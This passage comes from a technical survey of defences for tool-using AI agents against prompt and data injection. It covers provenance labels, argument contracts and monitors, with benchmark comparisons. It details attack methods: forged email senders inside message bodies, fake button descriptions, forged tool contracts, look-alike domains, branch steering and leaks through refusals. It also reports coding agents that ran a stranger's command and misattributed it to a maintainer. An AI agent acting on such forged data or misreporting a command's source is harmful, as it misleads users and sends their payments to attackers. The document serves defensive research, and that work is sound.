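A monitor can apply its rule correctly and still allow a payment to the wrong account if an attacker has gotten a false label onto a value or a false entry into a contract. Either way, the monitor's log looks normal because the recorded label satisfies the recorded contract. To find the error, someone has to compare the log with another record, such as the raw tool result or the approved copy of the contract.

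### Text that the model mistakes for a field

Suppose the user tells the agent to pay only invoices sent from accounts@acme.com. An attacker sends an email from his own address and formats part of the body to look like a second email from Acme's address. The mail tool returns one email, but the model treats it as two and takes the account number from the one that seems to come from Acme.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. Write M(I, T, U) for the model's output given instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. The attacker can add his text a only to U. If he plants an instruction and it works, the model behaves as if a belonged to the instructions:

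M(I, T, U + a) ≈ M(I + a, T, U)

If he injects data, the model behaves as if a belonged to the trusted data:

M(I, T, U + a) ≈ M(I, T + a, U)

Trusted data here means data that the tool or the agent itself supplies, such as the sender of an email, the identifier of a button or the record of earlier tool calls. The agent keeps working on the user's task, so its actions pass a check for whether they fit the request.

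Databases and web pages have long faced similar attacks, and the usual remedy is escaping, in which software marks special characters in untrusted text so that a parser won't treat them as structure. Escaping works because parsers follow exact rules, which language models don't. Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on data in JSON, a common format of named fields. The forgery succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases even though the tool had escaped the quotation marks. On summaries of web pages, it succeeded in 33% to 100% of cases.

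This kind of forgery also worked on real products. A crafted product review could make three web agents (Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser) press "Buy Now" when they were trying to open more reviews. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) ran a stranger's command because they attributed it to a project's maintainer. Claude Code repeated the false attribution in its approval prompt, describing the malicious package to the user as the maintainer's suggestion. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

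### Which labels survive

The forgery defeats any label that depends on a model's reading of the document. Agent-Sentry has the model name the source of each argument, and a deceived model will name Acme's email as the source. The classifier at the end of PACT's resolver can make the same mistake, although PACT assigns low trust to authority-bearing arguments of unclear origin before they reach the classifier.

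A label stays correct if the tool's parser sets it for each field before any model reads the result. The parser treats a forged sender in the body as part of the body and gives it the body's label. FIDES also hides the body from its planner, which adds protection.

A quarantined model that reads the email may return the attacker's account number when asked for Acme's. If its answer inherits the label of the whole email, the payment contract still blocks the number. A model could also give the wrong sender, so the software should always take the sender from the parsed field, never from a model.

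The "Buy Now" attack needs a different fix. The forged text reuses the identifier of a real button and attaches a false description that makes the button seem harmless. The identifier came from the tool, so its trusted label is correct, but that label doesn't record whether the description matches the button. The monitor has to look up the button and check what it does, just as it should look up the account behind a payee handle.

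The first kind of forgery appears in the logs as a mismatch. The parser recorded one email but the model's plan refers to two, or the model relied on a sender who appears in none of the parsed sender fields. Software can check for these mismatches after every call. The check won't catch the reused button identifier, because that identifier is on the parser's list, so the log also needs to record the object each identifier referred to.

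### The comparison on AgentDojo

Choi and colleagues added 108 data-injection attacks to AgentDojo, changed its tool results to JSON, and tested GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. With no defence, 49.1% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the benchmark's 935 ordinary planted instructions, so a model that resists planted instructions doesn't necessarily resist forged data.

| Defence | What it does | Data-injection attacks that succeeded |
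|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Searches incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model compare actions with the request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Fixes a plan, then runs it separately | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Makes field names unpredictable | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Uses a quarantined model but checks no labels | 25.0% |
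| CaMeL, normal tracking | Also checks labels on values | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tools and arguments by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict tracking | Also tracks indirect influence on values | 0% |

The two defences that look for suspicious text or actions barely helped. Prompt Guard detected none of the 108 attacks. AlignmentCheck referred 14 to a human reviewer, but for 13 of them it gave a reason unrelated to the forged data, which could easily lead the reviewer to approve the call. Progent did better, but it missed attacks on arguments that its policies didn't restrict.

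Only CaMeL's strict mode blocked every attack, and it reduced utility from 86.5% to 36.5%. Utility stayed at 81.4% with Progent and 83.3% with randomised names. The set of attacks was fixed, so an attacker who adapts to a particular defence might do better against the defences that let some attacks through.

### A label lost during extraction

The 23.1% for CaMeL's normal mode is partly due to a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the software failed to copy the result's label to the value. In the earlier invoice program, `email` would carry an untrusted label but the account number returned by `extract(email, "account number")` would not, so the payment policy would not block the payment.

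Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The results with no policies and with normal tracking differed by only two of the 108 attacks, so the label checks had almost no effect in this test. The test doesn't measure how well normal tracking would work with the bug fixed. Strict mode may have done better because of its additional tracking or only because it avoided the effects of the bug, and it may be possible to stop these attacks without such low utility.

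The earlier comparisons of CaMeL on AgentDojo would not have revealed such a bug, because keeping documents away from the planner stops planted commands even when labels are missing.

The bug is easy to find in a log that records labels before and after each step. For an extraction from inputs x₁ to xₙ, the output y should satisfy

τ(y) ≤ min(τ(x₁), ..., τ(xₙ)) and O(y) ⊇ O(x₁) ∪ ... ∪ O(xₙ).

Extraction must not raise a value's trust level or remove an origin from its label. The monitor can check this after every extraction and stop the task if the check fails. As with wrongly assigned roles, testing only on harmless tasks won't expose violations of this rule.

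### Randomised names

An attacker can imitate a field only if he knows what a real one looks like. Randomisation adds an unpredictable suffix to each field name when the tool runs, so `sender` might become `sender_f7x9k2`. The system then instructs the model to trust only fields with that suffix. In the JSON tests, randomisation reduced the attack success rate to at most 3%.

For web pages, the software replaces the predictable numbers on buttons and links with random identifiers. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, does this, and the button attack failed against it. In the web tests, no attack with a missing or wrong identifier succeeded, but attacks with a correctly guessed one succeeded 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A correct guess is unlikely, since six lowercase letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations (36⁶). A leak seems the greater danger, for instance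 if the agent reuses identifiers an attacker has already seen, so the software should generate new ones each time it reads a page.

The 28.7% of AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded had a common pattern. The attacker added a false item to a list, such as a transaction history, and the user asked about the whole list. The model included the false transaction in the total even though that transaction's field names lacked the right suffix. The better solution is to have ordinary code add up the records the parser found. A difference between that total and the model's would also expose the attack in the log. Randomisation can't protect formats without named fields, such as plain text or Markdown.

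Choi and colleagues also tried removing every character that could be mistaken for structure from untrusted fields. This stopped nearly all the JSON attacks, but utility on JSON fell from 81–85% to 68–72% because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters. Randomisation has less of a downside and is worth having, but it only makes the model less likely to misread a result, so a payment tool still needs labels that don't depend on the model.

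### Trusted documents with outside text in them

Sometimes a label is wrong even though nobody forged anything. Suppose a colleague in accounts forwards Acme's invoice to the user. The message comes from an internal address, so a monitor that labels messages by sender will treat the invoice's account number as internal. The same problem arises with support tickets that quote customers and with shared documents that contain pasted emails.

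The 40 mixed-source attacks mentioned earlier work this way. A check on provenance alone let them through, and the full version of IntentFlow stopped them. Ameur and colleagues also tested a basic version without the SQL parser, which let 11 through, all of them SQL queries. A check on intent can't help with the forwarded invoice, because the user never specified an account.

The fix is to label passages instead of whole documents. Mail software can often separate a forwarded message from the text above it, and many document editors record who wrote each part. Pasted text is harder to label, since the edit history attributes it to the colleague who pasted it. If the software can't determine who wrote a passage, the safe choice is to give the document the trust level of the least trusted person whose text it may contain.

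The log lists an internal document as the only origin of such a value. An auditor can search earlier external messages for the same string. If an account number in an internal note first arrived in an email from outside, the note's label was probably wrong. The monitor can run the same search before a payment, in time to prevent the loss.

### Tool results that start with too much trust

If a PACT contract gives a tool's results too high a label, the error affects every later call that uses those results. Fan and colleagues examined PACT's remaining errors on AgentDojo and found that wrong roles mostly caused needless blocks, while wrong provenance mainly affected chains in which web content ends up in an email.

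The USER minimum for recipients prevents the worst of this. But if a designer lowers it to TOOL_OUTPUT to let the agent look up "my manager", any tool whose output label is higher than it should be can supply a recipient. The two settings are unsafe together, even if each seemed harmless when reviewed separately.

PACT reduces the risk by defaulting to EXTERNAL for tools that read outside material. A designer who makes exceptions for particular fields has to know who can write to each one.

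To find where an attacker's text would appear in a benchmark's tool results, Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026), in *PIPES*, put a unique marker in each place the attacker could write, ran the tools and recorded which field returned each marker. A team could test its own tools the same way. Any field that returns a marker under a trusted label has the wrong label.

PACT keeps the full set of origins, so over-trusted results can also be found in the log. An auditor can list all allowed calls in which an authority-bearing value is ranked as more trusted than its least trusted origin. Some of these calls will be legitimate, such as one that uses an account number looked up in the register under a name from an email, but the rest need correcting.

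### Look-alike characters and lists

Errors in comparing strings can also produce a false label. IntentFlow's conversion of look-alike letters, described earlier, helps a monitor find a disguised address in an untrusted document, but it can be dangerous when the monitor compares a value with the user's request. Suppose an attacker registers a domain that looks like company.com but contains a Cyrillic "о". After conversion, the attacker's address matches the boss's address in the user's request and gets the label USER. If the email tool then receives the unconverted address, the message goes to the attacker.

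The monitor can avoid this by using the converted form to look for untrusted sources and requiring an exact match before it assigns a trusted label. Alternatively, it can pass the converted address to the tool, so that the tool uses the address the monitor checked. In either case, the log should contain both forms, because they look the same on a screen. IntentFlow detects network addresses with characters outside the basic Latin set, which covers part of the problem.

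Ameur and colleagues found two errors in IntentFlow by reading the log of individual decisions. The first was in how it handled lists, and it appears in the log as a call with more recipients than the contract authorizes. IntentFlow now avoids this error by tracing each item separately. The second left punctuation attached to the ends of web addresses. Both errors had affected every configuration they tested, and an overall success rate would not have explained either.

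IntentFlow later blocked all eight attacks designed to get around its string conversion. This is weak evidence, because the researchers strengthened the system with those kinds of attack in mind.

### False declarations about a tool

PACT drafts its contracts from each tool's names and descriptions, which the tool's supplier writes. A dishonest supplier could call the account argument `note` and describe it as free text. PACT might then classify the argument as content and accept a value for it from any source.

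The same descriptions also influence the model. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) explains that the agent's software puts each tool's name, description and parameter descriptions into the model's context before the user's request. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) tested ten models with identical malicious text in different places. The models treated the text as an instruction far more readily when it was in a tool's description than when it was in a tool's output. *ToFu* (2026) reports that descriptions often don't match what the tool does, because the supplier either exaggerates to get the tool chosen or hides a malicious purpose.

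*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) studies forged contracts in a system that hides dangerous tools from the agent. Each contract lists what a tool needs before it can run, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorization it requires. A gate calculates the most efficient sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal and shows the agent only the next one, so even a completely deceived agent can't call the others.

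An attacker can get past the gate by forging a tool's contract, without deceiving the agent. Suppose the user wants a summary of an email, and a forged contract states that the `send_email` tool needs no preparation and produces finished summaries. Sending an email now looks like the easiest way to get a summary, so the gate reveals the tool, and the attacker can use planted text to instruct the agent to use it. In tests, forging the tool's needs alone or its products alone never worked, but forging both always did. Lowering the stated risk alone or removing the required authorization alone worked in a quarter of cases.

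In an argument contract, the most dangerous entries to forge are the role, the minimum trust and the label on the tool's results, because forging any of them can let an untrusted value into an authority-bearing argument. This ranking depends on how this gate works.

Iyer and Babu propose three checks and add them one after another. The first verifies who signed the contract. The second compares every important field with a trusted reference copy and restores any that differ. The third compares what a tool produces with what its contract declares and discards anything undeclared. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

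| Attack | No checks | Signature | + reference copy | + result check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider forges the contract | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A trusted signer's contract claims too much | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The tool doesn't behave as its contract states | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

They then searched 2,048 combinations of forged fields and other attack settings. Each partial defence failed against at least one combination, but no combination defeated all three checks together. The search had also exposed a gap in an earlier version, which compared only the authorizations a tool could grant, so an attacker could delete the authorization the tool itself required and still keep a valid signature.

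The second check overwrites every forged field with the reference copy, so the final zero is less impressive than it looks. The tests do show that each check stops something the others miss, but all the protection now depends on that copy. If an attacker can change the copy, the system will restore his false entries.

A signature also proves only who wrote a contract, and the author may be the attacker. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), which describes a defence for tools that websites offer to agents, reports this limit in its evaluation. The defence's check of a tool's verified origin overrides the tool's description of itself, but it can't stop a malicious tool registered from the legitimate site.

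The third check runs after the tool has acted, so it can't reverse a payment, though it can keep a false result from justifying the next call. Tools with irreversible effects need a control before they run, such as a trial in a sandbox or confirmation by the user.

A practical way to protect argument contracts is to have a person approve each one and store its hash with the tool's schema. The monitor records the current hash with every decision, so the log shows which contract allowed a past payment. If the hash changes, the monitor blocks the tool until someone has reviewed the new version. A hash won't reveal a tool whose code never matched its description, so the reviewer also has to run the tool on test data and record what it does.

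### Limiting what each part of a result may assert

A correct label can also fail to prevent harm if the model draws a conclusion that the labelled text had no authority to support. In an example from Kariyappa and colleagues, a user asks for noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. Honest Bowl is rated 4.5 and Attacker Noodles 3.9, but Attacker Noodles writes in its own tags that the platform now rates it 4.9. The agent relies on the tag and orders there. The restaurant's identifier in the order comes from the platform, so an argument contract would not reject it.

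PIPES addresses this with contracts for the fields of tool results. Before the agent reads a result, a language model applies two checks to each free-text field:

1. Does the text convey the kind of information this field is supposed to contain?
2. Does it contradict or override information from a more trusted source?

The noodle tag fails both checks, because a restaurant's tags should describe its food and the platform's own rating field shows 3.9. Emails and web pages can contain almost anything, so PIPES also checks them against the agent's reason for requesting them. If the agent opened the inbox to find a login code from GitHub, PIPES checks that the message contains a code and comes from GitHub. In the experiments, the software removed any field, message or page region that failed a check.

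An attacking model had up to ten attempts per case and could see the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. PIPES lowered the average attack success rate across six sets of tasks from 84.7% to 2.3% for Gemma 4 31B and from 21.6% to 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model. Utility rose by about two points with each model, which is probably noise, since three of the six sets had only 20 tasks each. With Gemma, the strongest other defence tested, DRIFT, let through about 11% of attacks on average.

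These results are encouraging, but the checks rely on a language model reading the attacker's text, so PIPES can't offer the kind of guarantee that labels from a parser can. PIPES also uses numbers, yes-or-no values and fixed choices as trusted reference data once software has verified their format. A valid format doesn't make a number trustworthy, because a restaurant may set its own prices.

When PIPES misses a false claim, the log will contain a decision that conflicts with a more reliable field, such as an order from a "highest-rated" restaurant whose rating is 3.9. Code can catch this by sorting the ratings.

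PIPES doesn't verify whether a claim is true. Invoices are supposed to contain account numbers, so a doctored invoice passes both checks unless a more trusted source contradicts it. A payee register could be that source if the software supplies Acme's registered account along with the invoice and ranks the register above the invoice.

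## Harm that passes with every label and contract correct

The attacks in the previous section needed a false label or a false contract. When both are correct, the monitor guarantees only that each authority-bearing argument got its value from a permitted source. The guarantee doesn't cover the content of a message or whether the agent should have made the call.

### Harmful text in a permitted message

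Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise Acme's invoice and send the summary to a colleague in accounts. The colleague's address comes from the user's request and the body comes from the email, as the contract permits, so the monitor allows the call. But the invoice is the doctored one, so the summary repeats the attacker's account number and the colleague sends the payment there. The contract for payments did not apply because the agent never used a payment tool.

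In their main benchmark, Ameur and colleagues counted how many attacks of each kind got past IntentFlow:

| What the attack changed | Attacks | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Authority-bearing argument | 134 | 0 |
| SQL query | 34 | 0 |
| Date of an event | 8 | 0 |
| Email subject, event description or file contents | 24 | 24 |

The last two rows cover the 32 attacks on content and payload fields, 24 of which succeeded. Every attack on free text succeeded, so the overall rate of 12% depends mostly on how many such attacks the benchmark contains. If half of the 200 attacks had changed free text, the rate would probably have been about 50%. Ameur and colleagues put harmful text sent to an authorized destination outside their threat model. In a separate set of 42 attacks designed against IntentFlow, only four succeeded, and all four also hid an address or an instruction in a content field.

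Reviewing outgoing content addresses part of this problem. Software can search a message for account numbers, payment links and telephone numbers, and hold the message if any of them came only from an untrusted source. It can also check account numbers against the payee register, or add a line telling the colleague that the number comes from an outside email. Adding this line takes little work because the monitor already has the label.

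This review works for values that a program can recognise and look up. It won't catch a false statement such as "Acme has agreed to waive the inspection", which contains nothing to compare with a register. A language model could review the prose, but it would have to read the attacker's text and might treat it as true.

### Harmful calls built from trusted values

Planted text can also cause a harmful call in which every argument comes from a trusted source. For example, a user asks for a summary of the day's email, and text planted in one message leads the agent to delete tomorrow's board meeting. The meeting's identifier comes from the user's calendar, so a contract that accepts calendar identifiers allows the call. A tool without arguments, such as one that empties the trash, has nothing for an argument contract to check. Fan and colleagues exclude these tool-selection attacks from PACT's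 guarantee.

A fixed list of permitted tools would prevent the deletion. FIDES's rule that the decision to make a call must be trusted would also prevent it, but that rule reduces utility, as reported earlier.

Provenance labels and argument contracts don't help much when the harmful call resembles the one the user wanted. If the user asks the agent to pay Acme's invoice, planted text might get it to pay Acme twice. Both payments use the correct tool, account and amount, so a monitor can stop the second only if it keeps a record of the first.

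### Contracts over a sequence of calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor with such a memory. Its contracts apply to the whole sequence of tool calls, and each consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorizations, and the guarantee might be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

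Both parts consist of simple tests that a program can evaluate at each call. Some tests concern structure, such as whether the agent has called a certain tool or whether a field equals a stored value. Others compare a number with a limit, such as an amount or a count of earlier calls. ContrAgent combines the tests with operators from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. With G for "always" and U for "until", two rules might read:

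G(count(transfer) ≤ 2)

(¬refund U policy_check) ∨ G ¬refund

The first rule allows at most two transfers. The second forbids refunds until the agent has checked the policy, so an agent that never issues a refund also satisfies it.

Each rule corresponds to a finite automaton, a small machine that changes state with every call. When the agent proposes a call, ContrAgent updates the states and blocks the call if it would break a rule in a way that no later call could repair. For example, if a contract requires approval before a refund and limits refunds to $42, ContrAgent blocks a $50 refund before the tool runs, even if it was approved. A contract can also have ContrAgent redirect the call or ask a person. A language model helps draft the rules from policy documents, and people review them, but the checks themselves don't use a model.

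Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks that the agent correctly refused from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. Putting the procedures in the prompt raised correct refusals to 94% but lowered success on permitted tasks to 64%. This is good evidence that explicit rules about order and amount can work without blocking much else, but SOPBench measures compliance with procedures, not resistance to planted text.

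### What ContrAgent stopped and what it missed

To test ContrAgent on planted text, Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs. They gave it a provenance rule that treats a value as untrusted if it appears in a tool result but not in the user's request. ContrAgent blocks a call with side effects if its target is untrusted and outside a set of legitimate targets for the task.

With GPT-4o, this lowered the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%. Across 22 models, the pooled rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. The table compares ContrAgent with some other defences on GPT-4o, using AgentDojo's published attack success rates for the other defences.

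| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility | Added time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | None |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 85.5% | Longer prompt |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
| Classifier for planted text | 7.95% | 41.9% | About 50 ms |
| Choosing the tools in advance | 6.84% | 71.8% | About 500 ms |

Choosing the tools in advance stopped more attacks than ContrAgent at the same utility. ContrAgent is far faster and always gives the same verdict on the same run, but a half-second delay matters little for a payment. The two defences could work together.

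The 11.1% also relies on information a deployed monitor wouldn't have. Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference solution for each task and from its default environment. In the invoice example, this would be like giving the monitor Acme's correct account number. A second version, which learned its rules from recorded attacks, reached 0.79%, but they scored it on those same attacks. The replays also stop at the first block, so they don't show what the agent would have tried next.

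Xiao and colleagues report that in 82% of the missed attacks, the agent made no malicious tool call. For example, the planted text distracted the agent from its task or put the attacker's message into its reply to the user. In the other 18%, planted text steered the agent into a call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

If those shares apply to the pooled rate of 5.3%, attacks through legitimate values succeeded in about 1% of all cases (0.18 × 5.3%). That is not strong evidence that the gap is small, because AgentDojo's attackers mostly didn't try to exploit it, and an attacker who knew the monitor checked targets would have a reason to use legitimate ones.

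Limits on amounts and counts reduce the damage from such calls. For payments, it also helps to record paid invoice numbers and refuse to pay the same invoice twice. An attacker can still cause any harm that fits within the limits, such as an unnecessary $900 order from an approved supplier when the limit is $1,000. A rule that every payment must match an earlier order would prevent this if the agent can't create orders itself.

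### Influence without copying

Suppose the user says, "Pay Acme once the warehouse confirms delivery." A dishonest supplier sends an email that appears to come from the warehouse and says the goods have arrived. The agent takes the account from the register and the amount from the user's order, so the payment contains nothing from the email, even though the email caused it. Similarly, if the user asks the agent to hire whichever of two approved caterers has the better reviews, a false review can determine which one gets the money.

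Information-flow research distinguishes explicit from implicit flows. In an explicit flow, content from a source ends up in an argument, either copied or in a form from which one could recover it. In an implicit flow, the source changes whether a call happens, or which call, without supplying any of its content. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines the second kind by a comparison. Let c(r) be the call that the agent makes after reading a tool result r, and let ε be neutral text put in place of r. The result has influenced the call if

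c(r) ≠ c(ε),

and the influence is implicit if nothing from r appears in the call's arguments. In the warehouse example, c(r) is a payment to Acme and c(ε) is no payment.

A monitor can't easily apply this test, because it would have to rerun the model for every source it examined, and a model can give different answers to the same input. Even a clear result wouldn't be conclusive, because the user told the agent to act on the warehouse's message. Such requests are ordinary. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes a new benchmark, AgentPI, with five kinds of task in which the agent has to act on what it reads, such as following a configuration file or an if-then condition. None of the eight defences they tested provided strong protection, explainable decisions, high utility and low delay together.

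### Why tracking implicit flows costs utility

The strictest standard is non-interference, which for integrity means that untrusted input can't affect a protected action at all. In an ordinary program, one can often prove this by examining the branches. *GIF* (2026) explains that this standard works poorly for language models because any token may weakly affect any later one, so forbidding all influence leads to the label creep described earlier.

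Costa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about secrets. They write that full non-interference would essentially mean forbidding any call that might write to a public place after any call that might have read a secret. They instead prove that their planner satisfies a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of calls.

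The earlier results for FIDES's basic planner and CaMeL's strict mode show how much utility stricter tracking can cost.

CaMeL has an advantage here because its plan is a program whose branches are visible. Tracking can still miss an influence when a branch doesn't run, as *The LLMbda Calculus* points out. A payment program might contain:

```
hold = False
if mentions_dispute(email):
    hold = True
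if not hold:
    pay(acme, amount)
```

If the email doesn't mention the dispute, the second assignment never runs. A tracker that marks only the assignments that run gives `hold` a trusted label, even though the omission led to the payment. To prevent this, the tracker would have to mark every variable the branch could have changed, which would make still more values untrusted.

*GIF* proposes measuring how much information flows through a model call instead of checking whether any does. A policy could then ignore very weak influences. The measurement seems least useful in the warehouse example, where a single bit decides whether Acme gets paid.

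### Fixed plans that contain branches

A plan written in advance keeps planted text from adding new actions, but the text can still affect which branch the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. The paper studies agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. Their plans have to allow for pages nobody has seen yet, so they need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for AgentDojo. In one example, an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on the advertisement while following its plan for closing such notices.

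*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEER-Bench, a benchmark of 101 tasks for this problem. On the tasks that existing agents could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against one with a fixed plan, so fixing the plan gave almost no protection.

The paper's own system, COBRA, also limits what each branch may do. Before the agent sees any outside content, a planner lists the sites, tools and values allowed in each branch. Separate software then checks every outgoing web request and tool call against the list. COBRA stopped every attack and kept 97% of the utility of the fixed-plan agent.

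Zingrillo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the harmful action violates the limits on the branch, so their finding of zero successful attacks shows that COBRA enforces its limits. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who steers the agent between two branches that both stay within their limits. If the plan permits payments to either caterer, a false review can still determine which one the agent hires. COBRA also doesn't cover on-screen actions that produce no web request or tool call.

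When the agent chooses between permitted branches, the designer has to improve the evidence behind the choice. The agent could read the delivery status from the warehouse's database, which the supplier can't write to. If no such record exists, the monitor can ask the user for approval and show the statement the payment depends on and its source. The first option fails if the warehouse made a mistake, and the second fails if the user approves without looking. If neither is practical, the designer should assume that the attacker gets the branch he prefers and ask whether that outcome is acceptable.

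### What a refused call reveals

Blocking a call can itself leak information, through another implicit flow that starts with the refusal. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives an example in which planted text gets an agent to request an employee's salary record. The monitor blocks the request, so the agent receives none of the record's contents. But the refusal may show that the record exists and is protected, and the agent can then pass this on in a message to an outsider. The labels on that message look harmless because no data came from the record.

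An attacker learns little from one refusal but can have the agent make many attempts. If each attempt ends in either permission or refusal, n attempts can reveal up to n bits. A payment tool that refuses with either "payee not registered" or "amount over the limit" would let the attacker find out which suppliers a company uses.

Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) keeps a graph of tool calls and results, including refused calls. It links each refusal to the next call the agent proposes and blocks that call, because the refusal may have influenced it. In three hand-built scenarios, one of them a leak of this kind, ARM blocked every attack. A comparison monitor that checked only whether values had appeared earlier in the session missed all three. The scenarios involved no live model, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often it would block legitimate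 calls.

Chinaei acknowledges that the rule will block some harmless calls, may miss leaks that happen several steps later, and doesn't cover implicit flows in general. As the algorithm is written, a call blocked for following a refusal counts as a new refusal and blocks the next call too, so the agent could do nothing after its first refusal. A usable version would have to apply the rule only to calls that send information out, or let the user clear the link.

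A simpler measure is to give the agent the same message for every refusal and end the task after a few refusals. Girrens and Wang's SPA ends the attempt after one rejected plan. But a harmless agent then can't correct its mistake. ContrAgent instead tells the agent which step is missing, which helps it recover but would also help an attacker work out the rules. It seems sensible to send the detailed reason to the user and the log, and to give the agent details only about rules that aren't secret. Even a uniform message reveals that the monitor refused the call.

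### PACT on a wider range of harms

Fan and colleagues ran PACT on Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark that covers many kinds of unsafe behaviour besides prompt injection. PACT blocked 658 of 881 unsafe cases (74.7%). The results by category indicate where checks on arguments help:

| Kind of harm | Cases | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of property | 121 | 90.1% |
| Loss of availability | 125 | 89.6% |
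| Harmful code | 68 | 88.2% |
| Breaches of law or ethics | 186 | 78.0% |
| Physical harm | 110 | 70.9% |
| Data leaks | 136 | 65.4% |
| Misinformation | 135 | 48.1% |

The order makes sense because property losses often depend on a target or a command, while misinformation usually appears in a content argument, where PACT permits untrusted text. Fan and colleagues interpret the results the same way and say PACT isn't a general filter for unsafe content.

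PACT blocked 74.7% of the unsafe cases, but it also blocked 60.7% of the harmless ones, letting through only 277 of 705. A monitor that blocked 60.7% of all cases at random would have stopped about the same share of the unsafe ones, so PACT's advantage over random blocking is 14 percentage points. Fan and colleagues' version of FIDES had almost the same advantage, blocking 72.0% of unsafe cases and 57.9% of harmless ones.

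PACT blocked a smaller share of unsafe misinformation cases than of harmless cases across all categories. Without knowing the share of harmless misinformation cases it blocked, we can't say that it distinguished false content from true content at all. Checking claims against reliable records would address this harm more directly, but only where such records exist.

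## Testing a scheme and reading the published results

PACT's results on Agent-SafetyBench showed that the share of attacks a monitor blocks means little unless readers also know the share of harmless calls it blocks. A test can routinely compare the two by pairing each attack with a harmless task.

### Pairs of tasks

For each authority-bearing argument of each tool, the tester writes an attacked task and a harmless one. Both use the same tools and the same kinds of sources, and they differ only in one value or where it came from. A pair passes only if the harmless call runs and the attacked call doesn't, so a monitor that blocks everything or allows everything scores zero. A monitor that blocks a random share q of all calls passes q(1 − q) of the pairs, which is at most 25%.

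Recipients and accounts are the obvious starting point. The other pairs in the table cover problems that came up in earlier sections.

| What the pair tests | Harmless version | Attacked version |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The user names the boss and a web page supplies the body | The page supplies the address too |
| Value only a document can supply | The invoice lists Acme's usual account | The invoice lists another account |
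| Value passed through several tools | A tool reformats an address the user typed | The tool reformats an address from a web page |
| Alias | "My manager" becomes the manager's address | "My manager" becomes the legal team's address |
| List | The call invites the two people the user named | The call also invites a stranger |
| Forged metadata | Acme's verified address sent the email | The body of a stranger's email imitates a second email from Acme |
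| Value the user mentions | The user asks the agent to write to jo@rival.com | The user mentions jo@rival.com only to identify a complaint |

A monitor that uses only labels cannot pass the invoice pair, because both runs have the same labels. The pair therefore tests whether a scheme uses evidence other than labels, such as a payee register.

Leaving out tasks of this kind makes a strict scheme look better than it is. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that, like PACT, limits which sources may fill each sensitive argument. A language model adjusts the limits to the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. In harmless runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, 96 tasks failed after the monitor refused a call. In 83 of them, the correct value existed only in text an attacker could have written. For example, the account number for an electricity bill appeared nowhere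 else.

### Scoring the model and the monitor separately

An attack can fail because the model ignores the planted text or because the monitor stops the call. Suppose the model proposes the harmful call in a share p of attacked runs, and the monitor allows a share m of those calls. For attacks that need a single call,

attack success rate = p × m.

If p is 10% and m is 5%, the rate is 0.5%. It is also 0.5% if p is 0.5% and m is 100%, in which case the monitor does nothing.

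The log should therefore contain every call the model proposed and the monitor's decision on each. It also helps to give the monitor a fixed set of harmful calls without running a model, as Ameur and colleagues did in most of their tests. This measures m even if the model rarely falls for the attack. Live runs are still necessary because a refusal changes what the agent tries next.

Utility failures also need to be separated by cause, because a reader who sees only the completion rate might blame the monitor for all of them. In the harmless ROPE runs, 215 of 411 tasks failed, but 119 of those failures involved no refused call. Of those 119 tasks, 100 also failed with no defence.

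Old base models can distort both measures. If a model follows planted commands readily, a defence gets credit for stopping attacks that a newer model would have ignored. GPT-5.2, for instance, resisted nearly all ordinary planted instructions in the data-injection comparison, so even a perfect monitor could hardly have improved that score. Attacks using forged data succeeded far more often, so a defence could have made a larger difference there. An old model may also complete so few harmless tasks that adding a monitor can barely reduce its utility, as with Qwen-turbo in PACT's tests.

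### Supplied labels and rules learned from the test

With oracle labels and correct contracts, a working monitor should score close to 100% on any attack its rule covers. A lower score would reveal a bug or a bad rule, but a perfect score doesn't show whether the system could have produced the labels itself. IntentFlow, for instance, blocked 134 attacks using labels and contracts that were supplied to it.

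Running the same tasks four times separates the sources of error.

| | Correct roles | Inferred roles |
|---|---|---|
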